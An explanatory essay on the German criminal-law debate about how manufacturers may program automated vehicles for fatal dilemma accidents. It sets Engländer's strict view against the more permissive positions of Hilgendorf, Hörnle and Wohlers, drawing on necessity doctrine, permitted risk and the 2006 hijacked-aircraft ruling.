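# Armin Engländer and the German legal debate on how automated vehicles should act when someone must die

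## The dilemma cases and the German law of necessity

Armin Engländer, a professor of criminal law in Munich, published an article in 2016 on how a company may program a self-driving car for an accident in which one person can survive only if another dies. German lawyers call an accident a dilemma situation when one legally protected interest can be saved only by sacrificing another of equal rank. Such accidents will be rare, but the manufacturer (the company and its programmers) has to decide beforehand what the car will do in them, and under German law that decision may amount to homicide. Engländer's answer was strict. Eric Hilgendorf, and Tatjana Hörnle with Wolfgang Wohlers, have defended more permissive answers, and a federal Ethics Commission issued its own rules in 2017. All of them had to deal with a law of necessity that courts and scholars had developed for people caught in emergencies.

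Two cases show the difficulty. In the teenagers case, from Liane Wörner's *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0", 2019), five teenagers suddenly run into the road in front of an automated car. With traffic coming the other way, the car will kill all five unless it swerves to the right, where it will kill a mother and her child. In the occupant case, a simple form of a variant that Wörner also discusses, the car's occupant will die unless the car swerves and kills a pedestrian.

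### Offence, unlawfulness, guilt

German criminal lawyers test liability in three steps. They first check whether the conduct fits the definition of an offence, such as intentional killing under section 212 of the Criminal Code. If it does, they check for a justification, without which the act is unlawful. Finally, they consider guilt, meaning whether the person can be blamed for the unlawful act. An excuse removes the guilt, but the act remains unlawful.

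Someone with a justification and someone with an excuse both go unpunished, but the distinction affects other people's rights. Section 32 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Criminal Code* (1998), an official English translation, allows self-defence only against an unlawful attack. The victim of an excused act may therefore fight back, while the victim of a justified act has to put up with it. In *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, Mitsch (2018) recommends considering, before calling a manoeuvre justified, whether it would be tolerable to deny the person in its path the right of self-defence.

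The difference between a lawful act and an excused one also matters for complicity. Sections 26 and 27 of the German Criminal Code make it punishable to induce or assist another person's intentional unlawful act. Under section 29, each participant answers only for their own guilt, so one person's excuse does not protect a colleague who helped. A manufacturer that wants to sell thousands of cars programmed to react in a particular way therefore needs that reaction to be lawful. It can't safely rely on the chance that a court might later excuse someone.

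### The rules on necessity

Section 34 governs justifying necessity. It requires a present danger to life, limb, liberty, property or another legal interest that cannot be averted in any other way. Universität Trier's *Übersicht*, an outline for law students, defines danger as a likelihood of harm based on actual circumstances, and calls it present when it may turn into harm at any moment. Under the prevailing view, the person must also know of the danger when acting. The interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed, so equal interests are not enough. The act must also be an adequate means. The standard classroom example of this last condition, which Mitsch repeats, is taking blood by force to save a life. Saving the life plainly outweighs the harm of drawing blood, yet many lawyers find it intolerable that the donor should have to submit.

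The law of necessity allows greater harm to a person who is the source of the danger than to a bystander. Kunovic, Schäfer and Thomas (2023), in *Übersicht*, a Freiburg teaching sheet, call this defensive necessity and compare it to two Civil Code rules on property. A person in danger may damage a bystander's fence only if the harm they escape is far greater than the damage. They may harm the source of the danger, such as an attacking dog, as long as the harm is not out of proportion to the danger. Defensive necessity applies even when the person endangering others is attacking nobody and self-defence is therefore unavailable.

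In traffic, responsibility for the danger can depend on facts that are hard to detect from a moving car. Thomas Weigend, whom Mitsch quotes, imagines a man in the car's path who may be there because he is drunk, because his heart has failed, or because he is a police officer on duty. His responsibility differs in each case, and sensors will hardly detect the difference. The teenagers case is easier. If anyone created the danger, it was the teenagers. The mother and child are uninvolved until the car turns towards them, so defensive necessity offers no ground for hitting them.

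Excusing necessity, in section 35, is narrower. It applies only if the danger threatens the life, limb or liberty of the actor, a relative or someone else close to the actor. But it does not require a weighing of interests, as Universität Trier's *Übersicht entschuldigender Notstand, § 35 StGB* points out. A human driver in the occupant case who swerves to save her own life and kills the pedestrian acts unlawfully but is excused. She may lose that excuse if she could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because she caused it or because a special legal relationship obliged her to face it.

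Section 35 does not excuse someone who kills a few strangers to save many others, and many scholars fill this gap with an unwritten supra-legal excuse. Wörner describes its conditions by analogy with the statute: a tragic situation with no way out, a serious danger to life, limb or liberty, and no other excuse available. She adds that it is hard to reconcile with section 35, which deliberately extends no further than people close to the actor. The excuse is also unavailable to someone who caused the danger, such as a driver who was going far too fast and now cannot stop, an example Wörner takes from Engländer.

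There is little case law. In 1949 the supreme court of the British occupation zone spared from punishment doctors who had handed some psychiatric patients over to the Nazi killing programme and who said they had done so to save the rest. The Federal Court of Justice has not since made a similar decision, and the scope of the excuse remains uncertain.

### The switchman

The case on which German students learn all this is from 1951. Hans Welzel, a criminal law scholar, imagined a loose goods wagon racing downhill towards a passenger train. At the last minute a railwayman throws the points and sends the wagon onto the only siding, where men are unloading freight. It kills three of them, as he knew it would. (Josef Kohler had described a motorist in a similar position in 1915, a case that Wörner credits Engländer with rediscovering.)

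Wörner applies the three steps to the switchman's case. The switchman has intentionally killed three people, so the offence is complete. He cannot claim self-defence, because there was no unlawful attack to repel. He meets two requirements of section 34, since the danger to the passengers was present and he had no other means of averting it, but he fails its weighing test. On the overwhelmingly prevailing view, one may not weigh human lives against each other by quality (travellers against labourers) or by number (fifty against three). Wörner derives the rule that each life stands for itself from the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. Treating the deaths of some as made good by the survival of others would be offsetting victims. She shows where this would lead with an example from Jan Joerden, another criminal lawyer in the debate, in which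 surgeons could take the heart, lungs, kidneys and liver of one healthy person to save five patients.

Wörner reports basic agreement on this rule and says the Ethics Commission confirmed it. She also notes that some scholars, including Hilgendorf, have begun, with some regret, to reconsider it for cases as lopsided as one life against a hundred.

So diverting the wagon is unlawful. Section 35 does not excuse the switchman, because the passengers are strangers to him. The supra-legal excuse may apply, and his case is the textbook example of it.

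If the railwayman had left the points alone, he would have acted lawfully, however many people died on the train. Under section 13, failing to prevent a death is a crime only for someone with a legal responsibility to prevent it, and only if the failure is equivalent to actively causing the death. A railwayman might well have such a responsibility towards the passengers, but Wörner argues that the law cannot require him to meet it by sacrificing uninvolved workers.

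A variant of Joerden's shows that the result depends much more on the difference between acting and refraining than on the number of people at risk. Five people are now sitting in the runaway wagon, which is heading for a munitions train, and five workers are standing on the siding. On Wörner's reading of German law, the switchman may not divert the wagon onto the siding, because that would actively interfere with people who were safe, and only a substantially weightier interest could justify it. The occupant case has the same structure, with a car in place of the wagon.

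### The hijacked aircraft

The highest authority for the rule against weighing lives is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which declared section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act void. The provision allowed the air force, as a last resort, to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use as a weapon against human lives. The German parliament had passed the act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft in January 2003.

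Part of the court's reasoning concerned the limits on using the military inside Germany, but the part relevant to cars concerned the passengers and crew. The judges held that every human life is equally valuable, whatever a person's physical or mental state and however long they have left to live. By shooting the plane down, the state would treat the people on board as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". The court also held that being doomed anyway would not lessen the passengers' dignity, and that nobody could be sure in such confusion that they were doomed. It called the idea that travellers consent to such a fate when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but held that the state may use only constitutional means to do so.

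The court took a different view of a plane with only the attackers on board. It reasoned that holding them to the consequences of their own decision treats them as responsible persons, and that they can prevent the shooting at any time by giving up their plan. Their responsibility for the danger changes the result, much as it does in defensive necessity.

The court ruled on what a legislature may authorise the state to do, so any conclusion about a private manufacturer needs a further argument. It ruled out a statute that declared such a killing lawful in advance, but expressly declined to decide how criminal law would treat someone who gave or carried out the order anyway. A pilot who fired might therefore still have the supra-legal excuse.

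### Permitted risk

Under the doctrine of permitted risk, German law does not attribute every death a person causes to that person as a wrong, and where it does not, the question of necessity never arises. Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit, watches the road, and still hits and kills a child who darts out between two parked vans. Her driving caused the death, and she knew, as every driver does, that traffic kills people. But society accepts driving for its benefits and sets rules to limit its risks, and the law does not attribute the remaining harm to a driver who kept within those limits.

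Its exact place in the three steps is unsettled. Wörner notes that it usually limits attribution at the level of the offence, but that lawyers also invoke it as a principle behind certain justifications. The principle is attractive to carmakers because automated cars may well lower the total number of accidents. But it may not cover a programmer who writes a rule for the teenagers case, because the programmer specifies whom the car will hit, whereas the careful driver never chose to hit that child.

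### A decision made in advance

The switchman has seconds to act and can see the wagon, the train and the men on the siding, whereas a programmer works at a desk, perhaps years before any accident. Under section 8 of the Code, an offence takes place when the offender acts, whenever the result occurs, so the lawyer has to consider the programmer's situation at the time of programming. Mitsch argues that there is then no present danger to avert, as section 34 requires. If anything, the programming creates a danger for the people towards whom the car will one day steer. He also doubts that the danger is "not otherwise avertable", since such cars could be kept off the road altogether. Mitsch does not want that, and says nobody does, but he thinks anyone who relies on section 34 should explain why it does not count as an alternative.

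Taken strictly, this objection would prevent a programmer from invoking section 34 even for a swerve that breaks one person's leg to save another's life. Wörner assumes instead that the programmer must think through the future emergency and is bound by the rules that would apply in it. On this view, the car in the teenagers case must not swerve, which she concedes is hardly satisfying.

The excuses are easier to rule out, because Section 35 and the supra-legal excuse apply to a person under extreme pressure, and the programmer is under none. A human driver who swerved into the mother and child might escape punishment, but according to Wörner, a programmer who programmed the car to do the same would not.

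Even the line between acting and refraining becomes harder to draw, because somebody has to write the software either way. Weigend concludes that the programmer is forbidden both to program the car to kill the people ahead and to program it to kill the person at the side, and may leave the choice to a random generator. Wörner replies that the two prohibitions are not equivalent, because saving the teenagers ahead takes a positive command to swerve, while the programmer can spare the mother and child at the side by not writing one.

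When a vehicle is programmed, nobody knows who the victims will be. Wörner accepts this but thinks it changes nothing, because the programmer still applies the law rather than making it, and since the Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling on hijacked planes, not even parliament could permit the sacrifice of uninvolved people. But the passengers on a hijacked plane would already be trapped when the order to fire came, whereas the person who will one day stand at the roadside could, at the time of programming, just as well be one of the five in the road.

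## Engländer's view: the manufacturer may not save one life by taking another

Engländer published *Das selbstfahrende Kraftfahrzeug und die Bewältigung dilemmatischer Situationen* ("The Self-Driving Car and the Handling of Dilemma Situations") in a German criminal law journal in 2016. In a passage Mitsch quotes, he concludes that the manufacturer has a legal duty to program the car so that it does not avert a danger to its user's life by sacrificing another road user's life. An exception is conceivable only under the rules of defensive necessity, and only if the other person is the source of the danger. In that passage, Engländer does not account for the fact that a programmer can't know who will be standing where.

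### Kohler's motorist

Engländer starts with a human driver, the motorist in Kohler's case of 1915, who is heading for a group of people and can no longer stop in time. Whether he goes straight on, steers left or steers right, he will kill someone in the group. His situation is much closer to an automated car's than that of Welzel's switchman, because he is driving the car that will kill and can't avoid being involved. The switchman comes across an accident that is already under way, and he can obey the law by leaving the points alone.

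Everyone in Kohler's group is already in danger, so the motorist does not involve an outsider. Wörner reports that, under the prevailing view, killing some members of an endangered group to save the others is still unlawful, because the person who does so has to choose who will die. The motorist has at most an excuse, and Engländer denies him the supra-legal one if he was driving far too fast.

Wörner is somewhat more lenient with a programmer who has to plan for Kohler's case. She thinks the programmer has a duty to every member of the group to avoid hitting them, and may program the car to swerve as long as this sacrifices nobody outside the group. If the car swerves towards free space and still hits someone, she would ask whether the programmer was negligent, and permitted risk would limit even that liability.

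### From the motorist to the manufacturer

Nobody inside a fully automated car is steering. Engländer observes that somebody set the car in motion, but he doesn't expect the occupants to keep watching the road after that. Mitsch cites him on both points and compares the occupants to taxi passengers, whom nobody would blame for failing to grab the wheel. The lawyer then has to look to the manufacturer, who fixed the manoeuvre in advance.

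Wörner names Engländer and Jan Joerden as leading defenders of the view that the switchman's rules also apply to the manufacturer. She also lists Engländer among the scholars who refuse to reconsider the ban on weighing lives. Joerden explains the reasoning at length in his chapter for Hilgendorf's collection *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017). In his example, a car carrying five people rolls out of a garage exit into the path of an automated car, which can no longer brake in time. The automated car could avoid hitting the five by mounting the footpath, but a child is playing there.

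Joerden argues that a human driver would have to stay on the road. If she steered toward the child, she might have an excuse, but a marksman who saw what she was doing could lawfully stop her. The five people in the other car could not lawfully save themselves at the child's expense either, even if they had the means. The program determines in advance what the car will do in the driver's place, and Joerden sees no reason to let a manufacturer choose the unlawful manoeuvre when a lawful one is available. He rejects a random generator for the same reason, comparing it to having a car draw lots on whether to drive through town at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour.

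Joerden also puts the ban on weighing lives in quasi-mathematical form. If one life has infinite value, five lives or a hundred have the same infinite value. A greater number of lives can then never meet section 34's requirement that one side substantially outweigh the other. This argument illustrates the ban but does not justify it. Taken literally, it would also make saving one of five people as good as saving all five, which hardly anyone believes.

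The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that, as long as nobody knows who the victims will be, a program that minimises deaths can be in everyone's interest, much as vaccination is. Joerden replies that a man who plants a time bomb can't plead that he didn't know who would be walking past when it went off. He adds that nobody programs a vaccine to kill a particular person under predefined conditions. The bomb example does show that someone can intend to kill without knowing who the victim will be. But a bomb makes nobody safer, whereas the philosophers' program might lower each person's risk of dying, so the comparison doesn't answer their main argument. Joerden also replies that such a calculation is a matter for parliament, within constitutional limits, and not for criminal law.

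A manufacturer that programs the swerve anyway can't rely on section 35. Engländer's reason, as Mitsch reports it, is that the personal link is missing, because neither the manufacturer nor anyone close to it is in danger. Joerden's reason is that a programmer is under no psychological pressure. The choice of reason matters for users who alter their car's programming so that it always protects them, a case Engländer also discusses. Such a user has the personal link, because he is protecting his own life. But he makes the change at leisure, before there is any present danger, so on Joerden's reason he has no excuse either.

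### Permitted risk for staying on course

Even if the car may not swerve, the manufacturer is still responsible for the people the car hits by staying on course. Sander and Hollering, two critics of automated driving whom Mitsch and Wörner both cite, think a charge of intentional homicide is plausible and warn against allowing such cars on the road too soon. Engländer accepts permitted risk as a defence for the manufacturer, but only within narrow limits.

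Engländer rejects permitted risk as a general solution. Hilgendorf and others want it to cover all programming for dilemma situations, including manoeuvres that section 34 cannot justify. Mitsch, who agrees with them, lists Engländer among the opponents, along with Volker Erb, Joerden, and Sander and Hollering. Yet according to Wörner, Engländer accepts permitted risk for the deaths that follow when a manufacturer programs the car not to swerve. She associates him with the argument that automated driving promises fewer accidents for everyone, and that this benefit should not be given up to avoid the injuries its programming will occasionally cause.

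The two positions are compatible if permitted risk covers only the harm that remains when the manufacturer has followed the rules. A manufacturer that programs a car to swerve into a bystander breaks the rule against killing. The lives its cars save elsewhere can't make up for this, because that would mean offsetting victims against each other. If the manufacturer keeps the car in its lane instead, it doesn't divert the danger onto anyone, and any deaths that still occur are part of the risk society accepted when it allowed such cars on the road.

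Joerden argues that permitted risk does not cover the swerve. He compares it with a fireman in a burning house who throws a child from a fifth-floor window because this is the child's only chance, and the child dies in the fall. Many lawyers would call this permitted risk, but the fireman took the risk for the sake of the child he threw, whereas a car that mounts the footpath kills a child for the benefit of other people. Joerden adds that some lawyers limit permitted risk to negligence, whereas someone who programs the car to swerve knows that it may kill and accepts this, which is enough for intent in German law.

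This last point could be a problem for Engländer. A programmer who has the car stay in its lane also knows that people may die, and may accept it in the same way. Because the programmer's knowledge doesn't separate the two programs, Engländer needs the distinction between diverting a danger and letting it run its course. Anyone who thinks that distinction makes little sense for software will find his treatment of permitted risk arbitrary.

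### The two test cases

In the teenagers case, the car must brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, and all five teenagers die. Engländer's conclusion, as Mitsch quotes it, covers only dangers to the car's user. But it rests on a ban on weighing lives, which equally forbids saving the teenagers by killing the uninvolved mother and child. The manufacturer is not liable for the five deaths because they fall under permitted risk.

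Applied to the occupant case, Engländer's conclusion means that the car may not kill the pedestrian, so the occupant dies, even though section 35 would excuse a human driver who swerved. Wörner reaches the same result and says that anyone who chooses an autonomous car thereby agrees to it. She admits that carmakers and their future customers will find this uncomfortable.

The result changes if the person beside the road is the source of the danger. Suppose a man has pushed a heavy skip into the car's path, and the car can save its occupant only by swerving into him. On Engländer's view, the manufacturer may be allowed to program that swerve. But the manufacturer would have to make sure that the car could distinguish this man from a passer-by.

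### Can a car recognise who caused the danger?

Mitsch doubts that any car could do this and complains that Engländer shows no awareness of the problem. He quotes two scholars who recognise it. Weigend (2017), in *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?*, gives the example of a man in the road who may be drunk, ill or a police officer on duty. Erb argues that weighing interests under section 34 includes judging how far each person is responsible for the emergency, and that no sensors or computing power will ever make this possible. A computer that could make such legal judgments could in principle replace judges and prosecutors, which he called completely utopian in 2017.

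Mitsch adds cases of his own. In one, a car has to avoid an obstacle that may kill its occupants, but a young mother is on the left and her four-year-old, who has run after a ball, is on the right. The mother signals desperately that the car should hit her instead. Mitsch thinks her consent, combined with necessity, could justify killing her, while nothing could justify hitting the child. A human driver could see her signals and act on them. In another case, a man at the roadside is pointing a loaded pistol at someone across the street. If he is a robber, the car may run him over to defend his victim, but he may also be a police officer making a lawful arrest. Mitsch concludes that the program will reproduce the law of necessity only in part and will sometimes make the wrong choice.

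A computer that can interpret a mother's gestures or apply a legal standard to a described set of facts no longer seems far-fetched. But a camera can't see whether a man has collapsed from drink or from a heart attack, and a car has a fraction of a second to find out.

Engländer could answer that he never said a car can recognise who is responsible. In the sentence Mitsch quotes, he describes when the law might permit a lethal swerve, but he doesn't say that manufacturers must use that permission. If the car can't determine who pushed the skip, the general rule applies and it stays on course. The occupant then dies although the law might have allowed the car to save her. That is a serious drawback, but the car kills no passer-by. A manufacturer could leave the exception out of the software and still fulfil the duty Engländer describes.

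This answer works less well for injuries. If a swerve would save a life but break a bystander's leg, responsibility hardly matters, since the life substantially outweighs the leg. But if both sides face serious injuries of roughly the same kind, responsibility may determine who should be spared, and a car that can't detect it will sometimes spare the wrong person. Engländer's rule about lives doesn't settle such cases, which are surely more common than true dilemmas.

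Timing could also deprive Engländer of the exception, because defensive necessity too requires a present danger, which Mitsch finds missing at the time of programming. This hardly matters to Engländer for swerves into uninvolved people, since he considers them unlawful in any case. In his work on self-defence, according to Mitsch, Engländer judges whether an attack is present by its result and not by the attacker's conduct. A possible solution would be to judge likewise whether a danger is present at the moment when the program takes effect.

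### Is permitted risk needed at all?

Wörner accepts Engländer's result but thinks he does not need the concept of permitted risk to reach it. In her view, a programmer who writes no command to swerve is in the same position as the switchman who leaves the points alone.

She considers the argument from safety correct but would apply it to a different kind of accident, one in which the programmer has written the right rules but the car misinterprets its surroundings. It may react as if it were in a dilemma because it has failed to detect a way out. She expects such accidents to be the majority in practice. Her article opens with two fatal crashes that both involved errors of perception. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot misidentified a white lorry trailer as an overhead sign and tried to drive under it, which killed the driver. Two years later a self-driving Uber car failed to detect a woman pushing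 her bicycle across the road in the dark and hit her without braking.

Engländer could reply that the comparison with the switchman leaves out most of what a manufacturer does. The switchman neither built the wagon nor sent it down the hill, whereas the manufacturer designed and sold the car knowing that cars of this kind would one day kill someone. The missing command to swerve is a small part of that conduct. Mitsch similarly asks why a programmer who knowingly writes software for such cars isn't already guilty of attempted homicide. Permitted risk provides an answer because it covers the decision to put the car on the road. Saying that the programmer only left out a command doesn't answer Mitsch's question.

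The choice between the two routes could matter in court, because permitted risk protects only those who take proper care. For a manufacturer, Brian Valerius explains in another chapter of Hilgendorf's collection, this means that its programming and protection against hackers must match the state of science and technology at the time. It must also keep monitoring the product after the sale and recall it if necessary. If the five teenagers die because the manufacturer sold the car with an outdated braking system, Engländer's defence fails. On Wörner's account, the decision not to swerve is still lawful, and a prosecutor would have to base the charge on the brakes.

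## Hilgendorf, Hörnle and Wohlers: programming judged as permitted risk

Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer in Würzburg and a member of the Ethics Commission, relies more heavily on permitted risk than Engländer does. His chapter *Autonomes Fahren im Dilemma* ("Autonomous Driving in a Dilemma"), in the 2017 collection he edited, distinguishes whether the car acts lawfully when it kills a particular person from whether the manufacturer is criminally liable for having built a car that would do so. Hilgendorf argues that the killing is unlawful and wrongs the victim, but that a careful manufacturer has committed no wrong and so is not criminally liable.

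### Fewer deaths as a lesser wrong

Hilgendorf writes in this chapter that saving even 100,000 lives could not make it lawful to kill one innocent person, although Wörner counts him among those reconsidering the ban on weighing lives. Hilgendorf concedes only that having more lives at stake puts more pressure on whoever has to decide, which may be a reason to excuse that person.

But Hilgendorf denies that numbers are therefore irrelevant. Suppose three children jump out in front of a car in a narrow street, and it can't stop. It will hit all three if it goes straight on, two if it steers right, and one if it steers left. Hilgendorf thinks the car must steer left. Killing the one child is still unlawful, but it is a smaller wrong than killing two or three, and the law requires the smallest wrong possible. He calls this a gradation of wrong.

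He starts from a premise he shares with his opponents, that every individual has supreme value. If that is so, the law can't treat the second and third child as negligible. He also imagines a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it, on the theory that one death is as bad as many. He admits in a footnote that much of our revulsion at this comes from the unequal treatment of the two regions. A better example is his developer who hates people and programs the car always to kill as many as it can, because the number of dead is the only thing wrong with that program apart from the developer's motives.

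The number of lives already matters elsewhere in German law. A court may punish a killer more severely for several victims than for one. If the police can carry out a necessary operation in two equally effective ways, one endangering a single bystander and the other five, Hilgendorf thinks they must choose the first. But this example supports counting lives only where the options are otherwise alike, because the police are not diverting a danger from five people onto someone who was safe.

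The Basic Law forbids basing the choice on age, gender, ethnic origin or state of health. The car may take the likelihood of harm into account, since section 34 refers to the degree of danger. It should expose one or even two people to a slight risk of death if it would otherwise almost certainly kill someone. Hilgendorf is less sure about a choice between two cyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The one with the helmet is more likely to survive, but steering at him would penalise caution and give people a reason to ride unprotected. Hilgendorf still forbids a manoeuvre that would almost certainly kill the unprotected cyclist. In other cases the car could ignore the helmet, though he calls this only one of several defensible options.

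### Who was already in danger

The duty to minimise deaths applies only if all the potential victims were in equal danger before the car reacted. If a car is heading for three injured people lying in the road and could avoid them only by killing a man at the roadside, Hilgendorf says it should not swerve. Only the three are in danger at first, and swerving would redistribute the chances of survival at the man's expense. Hilgendorf thinks the supreme value of the individual rules this out, although he concedes that ordinary moral opinion is not entirely clear on this.

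On his view, the car in the teenagers case therefore stays in its lane and the five die. Engländer reaches the same result, so the two scholars are much closer than the dispute over permitted risk suggests.

Hilgendorf reaches this result without distinguishing between acting and refraining. In his view, a car that drives straight into someone has actively hit them, since otherwise a large share of road injuries would count as omissions. A marksman who shoots someone could nearly always have aimed to one side, but nobody would call the shot an omission. At a fork where the car has to turn left or right, it cannot do nothing. This is a serious objection to Wörner's claim that the programmer only leaves out a command.

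Hilgendorf's own criterion depends on when one compares the dangers. He compares them at the moment the car's system decides. But he also thinks the captain of a crashing airliner must bring it down over thinly populated land rather than a city, and he explains in a footnote that the people in both places are in "normatively equal" danger while the plane is still far away. A programmer is even further from the accident than the pilot. If distance makes dangers equal, everyone is equally endangered while the programmer is writing the software, and the duty to minimise deaths would require the car to hit the mother and child. Hilgendorf's ninth thesis forbids that, but he doesn't explain why distance matters for the pilot and not for the programmer.

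The chapter is less clear about the occupant case. Hilgendorf writes that a manufacturer may program the car to protect its occupants "under all circumstances", which taken alone would let it kill the pedestrian. But his examples concern when a car must endanger its occupants for others. It need not drive into a concrete pillar to spare a group of people lying in the road, even if more people would survive. If it is heading for a broken-down lorry full of explosives, however, and the blast would kill the three people in the lorry as well as the car's driver, it must try to swerve even at great risk to the driver. The car does not save its occupants by killing an outsider in either example. The ninth thesis contains no exception for occupants, so the more consistent reading is that the car must spare the pedestrian and the occupant dies.

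### Why the manufacturer is not liable

Engländer treats permitted risk as a reason not to attribute a death to anyone, whereas Hilgendorf treats it as a limit on the care the law can demand, and so as protection against a charge of negligence. Hilgendorf compares collision-avoidance systems with airbags, which save many lives and occasionally kill someone. Nobody blames the manufacturer if the airbag was as safe as the state of the art allowed. In the same way, developing and installing a well-designed collision-avoidance system is not wrongful conduct, even though a death it later causes is a wrong to the victim. According to Wörner, Hilgendorf had already argued for permitted risk in October 2015 as an expert witness before a committee of the Bavarian parliament.

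Permitted risk protects a manufacturer only if it follows the rules described above, so a manufacturer that programs a car to swerve into uninvolved people loses the protection. The doctrine doesn't determine which manoeuvre is correct, although Wörner describes Hilgendorf as wanting to solve every kind of dilemma through it.

The manufacturer must also take much the same care, before and after the sale, as Valerius requires. Hilgendorf takes a further limit from the criminal lawyer Karl Binding, who wrote in 1919 that the law tolerates more risk the more indispensable an activity is. Any risk beyond what the benefit requires remains blameworthy. But Hilgendorf would not oblige a manufacturer to spend so much on safety that the expense endangered its competitiveness or existence. He suggests that a public authority test such algorithms before they reach the market, much as the TÜV inspects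 cars.

His version of permitted risk rules out only negligence, so he also has to show that the manufacturer doesn't kill intentionally. He argues in a footnote that although deaths are statistically almost certain, nobody knows in advance when, where or whom the cars will kill. But Joerden's man with the time bomb doesn't know that either, and he plainly intends to kill. The comparison with airbags is more persuasive but imperfect, because an airbag kills when something goes wrong, whereas the car in the example of the three children hits the one child when it is working as programmed.

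Hilgendorf objects that Engländer denies the car's user the benefit of permitted risk because a different program would have prevented the death. But only the manufacturer could have written a different program, and Engländer later grants the manufacturer permitted risk under certain conditions. Hilgendorf seems right that a user who sets off in a properly working car isn't negligent in the first place, since he can't foresee the particular accident.

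Hilgendorf insists that the car's victim need not put up with being killed, because the killing remains unlawful. The victim may dodge or fight back, though usually under the necessity rule in section 34, since self-defence requires an attack by a human being. Helpers may wreck an empty car, but this right to resist is much weaker when there are passengers inside. In a case Mitsch describes, an automated car is about to run over an unconscious man, and a lorry driver saves him by ramming the car, killing its occupants. The occupants were not driving and attacked nobody, so the lorry driver can't rely on self-defence. Mitsch adds that section 34 doesn't allow anyone to kill them either, because necessity protects them as bystanders.

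### Is the programmer a switchman?

Wörner attributes a bolder argument to Hilgendorf and to Frank Peter Schuster, who wrote a reply to Joerden from the carmakers' point of view. On this argument, the law can at most excuse the switchman, because he decides under extreme pressure and breaks an existing rule to save the larger group. A programmer works calmly, before anyone's role in an accident is settled, and sets general rules to reduce the overall risk. Keeping the number of deaths low is part of that task, so the program can even be lawful.

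The argument is strongest if one compares the programmer to a traffic planner. A city that moves lorries from a street with a school to a quieter one puts some residents in greater danger so that fewer people die overall. Nobody accuses the planner of sacrificing whoever is later run over in the quieter street. But in his chapter, Hilgendorf uses the victims' anonymity only to deny intent, and he says that no such killing can be justified.

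Wörner replies that a programmer who doesn't know the victims must still apply the law and can't make it. She adds that he faces no actual emergency and prescribes a killing for a whole series of future cases. The more his decision resembles a general rule, the closer it comes to the law that the Constitutional Court struck down.

Wörner also considers whether permitted risk could justify the swerve directly. German law recognises some justifications of this kind, such as citizen's arrest and presumed consent. They apply when someone with a plausible reason for acting has to act without being able to find out the true facts, and the ordinary rules would give an unsatisfactory answer. A programmer does have to decide without being able to know the facts. But Wörner thinks that wanting a way out of the dilemma is not reason enough, and that the ordinary rules are right to forbid sacrificing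 an uninvolved person. This argument works against Hilgendorf, who shares her view of the ban, but it has less force against anyone who doubts the ban.

Engländer's reasoning supports her only in part. He agrees that the switchman's rules bind the manufacturer, but he denies the manufacturer an excuse because the personal link is missing, which has nothing to do with pressure or with who makes the rules. He also accepts permitted risk for a car that stays in its lane, and so allows the general gain in safety to count in the manufacturer's favour, an argument the switchman cannot make.

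### Hörnle and Wohlers

Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers are willing to reopen the question that Hilgendorf regards as settled. In *The Trolley Problem Reloaded* (Wohlers and Hörnle 2018), they ask how to program autonomous vehicles for dilemmas of life against life. Mitsch counts them among the scholars who use permitted risk for collisions that section 34 can't justify. He also cites them for the point that there is no present danger while the programmer is at work. If that is right, a programmer can hardly rely on section 34 at all and must rely much more on permitted risk.

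According to Wörner, they argue from different foundations. They want German lawyers to engage with the approaches of the English-language trolley debate, many of which judge an act by its consequences. They stress the circumstances of the individual case and want to consider surveys of public opinion. They also accuse their opponents of blocking discussion. Wörner replies that they don't address their opponents' weighty arguments, and she doubts that survey results should decide how far the law protects life.

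She connects their interest in surveys with *Terror*, a play by Ferdinand von Schirach about a soldier who shoots down a hijacked passenger plane. Hilgendorf reports that about 86 per cent of viewers voted to acquit the soldier after the film version was broadcast in October 2016. It is hard to draw a rule for cars from this vote, because a viewer might have thought the shooting was lawful, or that it was unlawful but the soldier deserved an excuse, and only the first opinion would help a programmer.

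Mitsch cites Wohlers and Hörnle as sharing Erb's doubt that a computer could ever judge responsibility for an emergency. Mitsch also quotes their observation that the person inside the vehicle made no decision and the programmer is far away. Yet Wohlers and Hörnle consider Sander and Hollering's warning against approving automated cars too soon to be overly pessimistic.

Permitted risk may protect the manufacturer, but the doctrine has no rule for choosing between victims. Neither Mitsch nor Wörner reports that Wohlers and Hörnle offer one, whether based on the number of victims, on whether they are occupants or outsiders, or on personal features. One can't infer their answers from an openness to consequences either. Counting deaths alone would favour swerving in the teenagers case, but would give no answer in the occupant case, where one person dies either way.

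### Not knowing one's place

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin offer the most ambitious defence of programming cars to minimise deaths. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2015), they argue that such a program is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. Wörner also connects this idea with Hilgendorf and Schuster, because in the argument she attributes to them, the programmer sets rules before anyone has a role in the accident.

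The teenagers case shows how the argument works. Suppose you know that you will be one of the seven people at risk, with an equal chance of being any of them. Your chance of dying is five in seven if the car stays in its lane and two in seven if it swerves. You would choose the swerve, and so would everybody else.

But people are not equally likely to be in each place. Swerving lowers a person's risk only if they are more likely to be in the road than at the roadside when such an accident happens. A careful mother who never runs into traffic but walks her child along that pavement every day might be at the roadside in nine out of ten such accidents that involve her. Her chance of dying in one is then 10 per cent if cars stay in their lanes and 90 per cent if they swerve. The swerving program raises her risk even though it reduces the total number of deaths.

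One could ask her to set aside what she knows about her own habits and choose as if she might be anyone. But then the rule would no longer rest on her own advantage. She would have to accept a greater danger so that fewer people die overall, and the dispute is about whether the law may demand this of her. The Federal Constitutional Court also struck down the provision on hijacked planes, even though parliament couldn't have known who would be on board when it passed the law.

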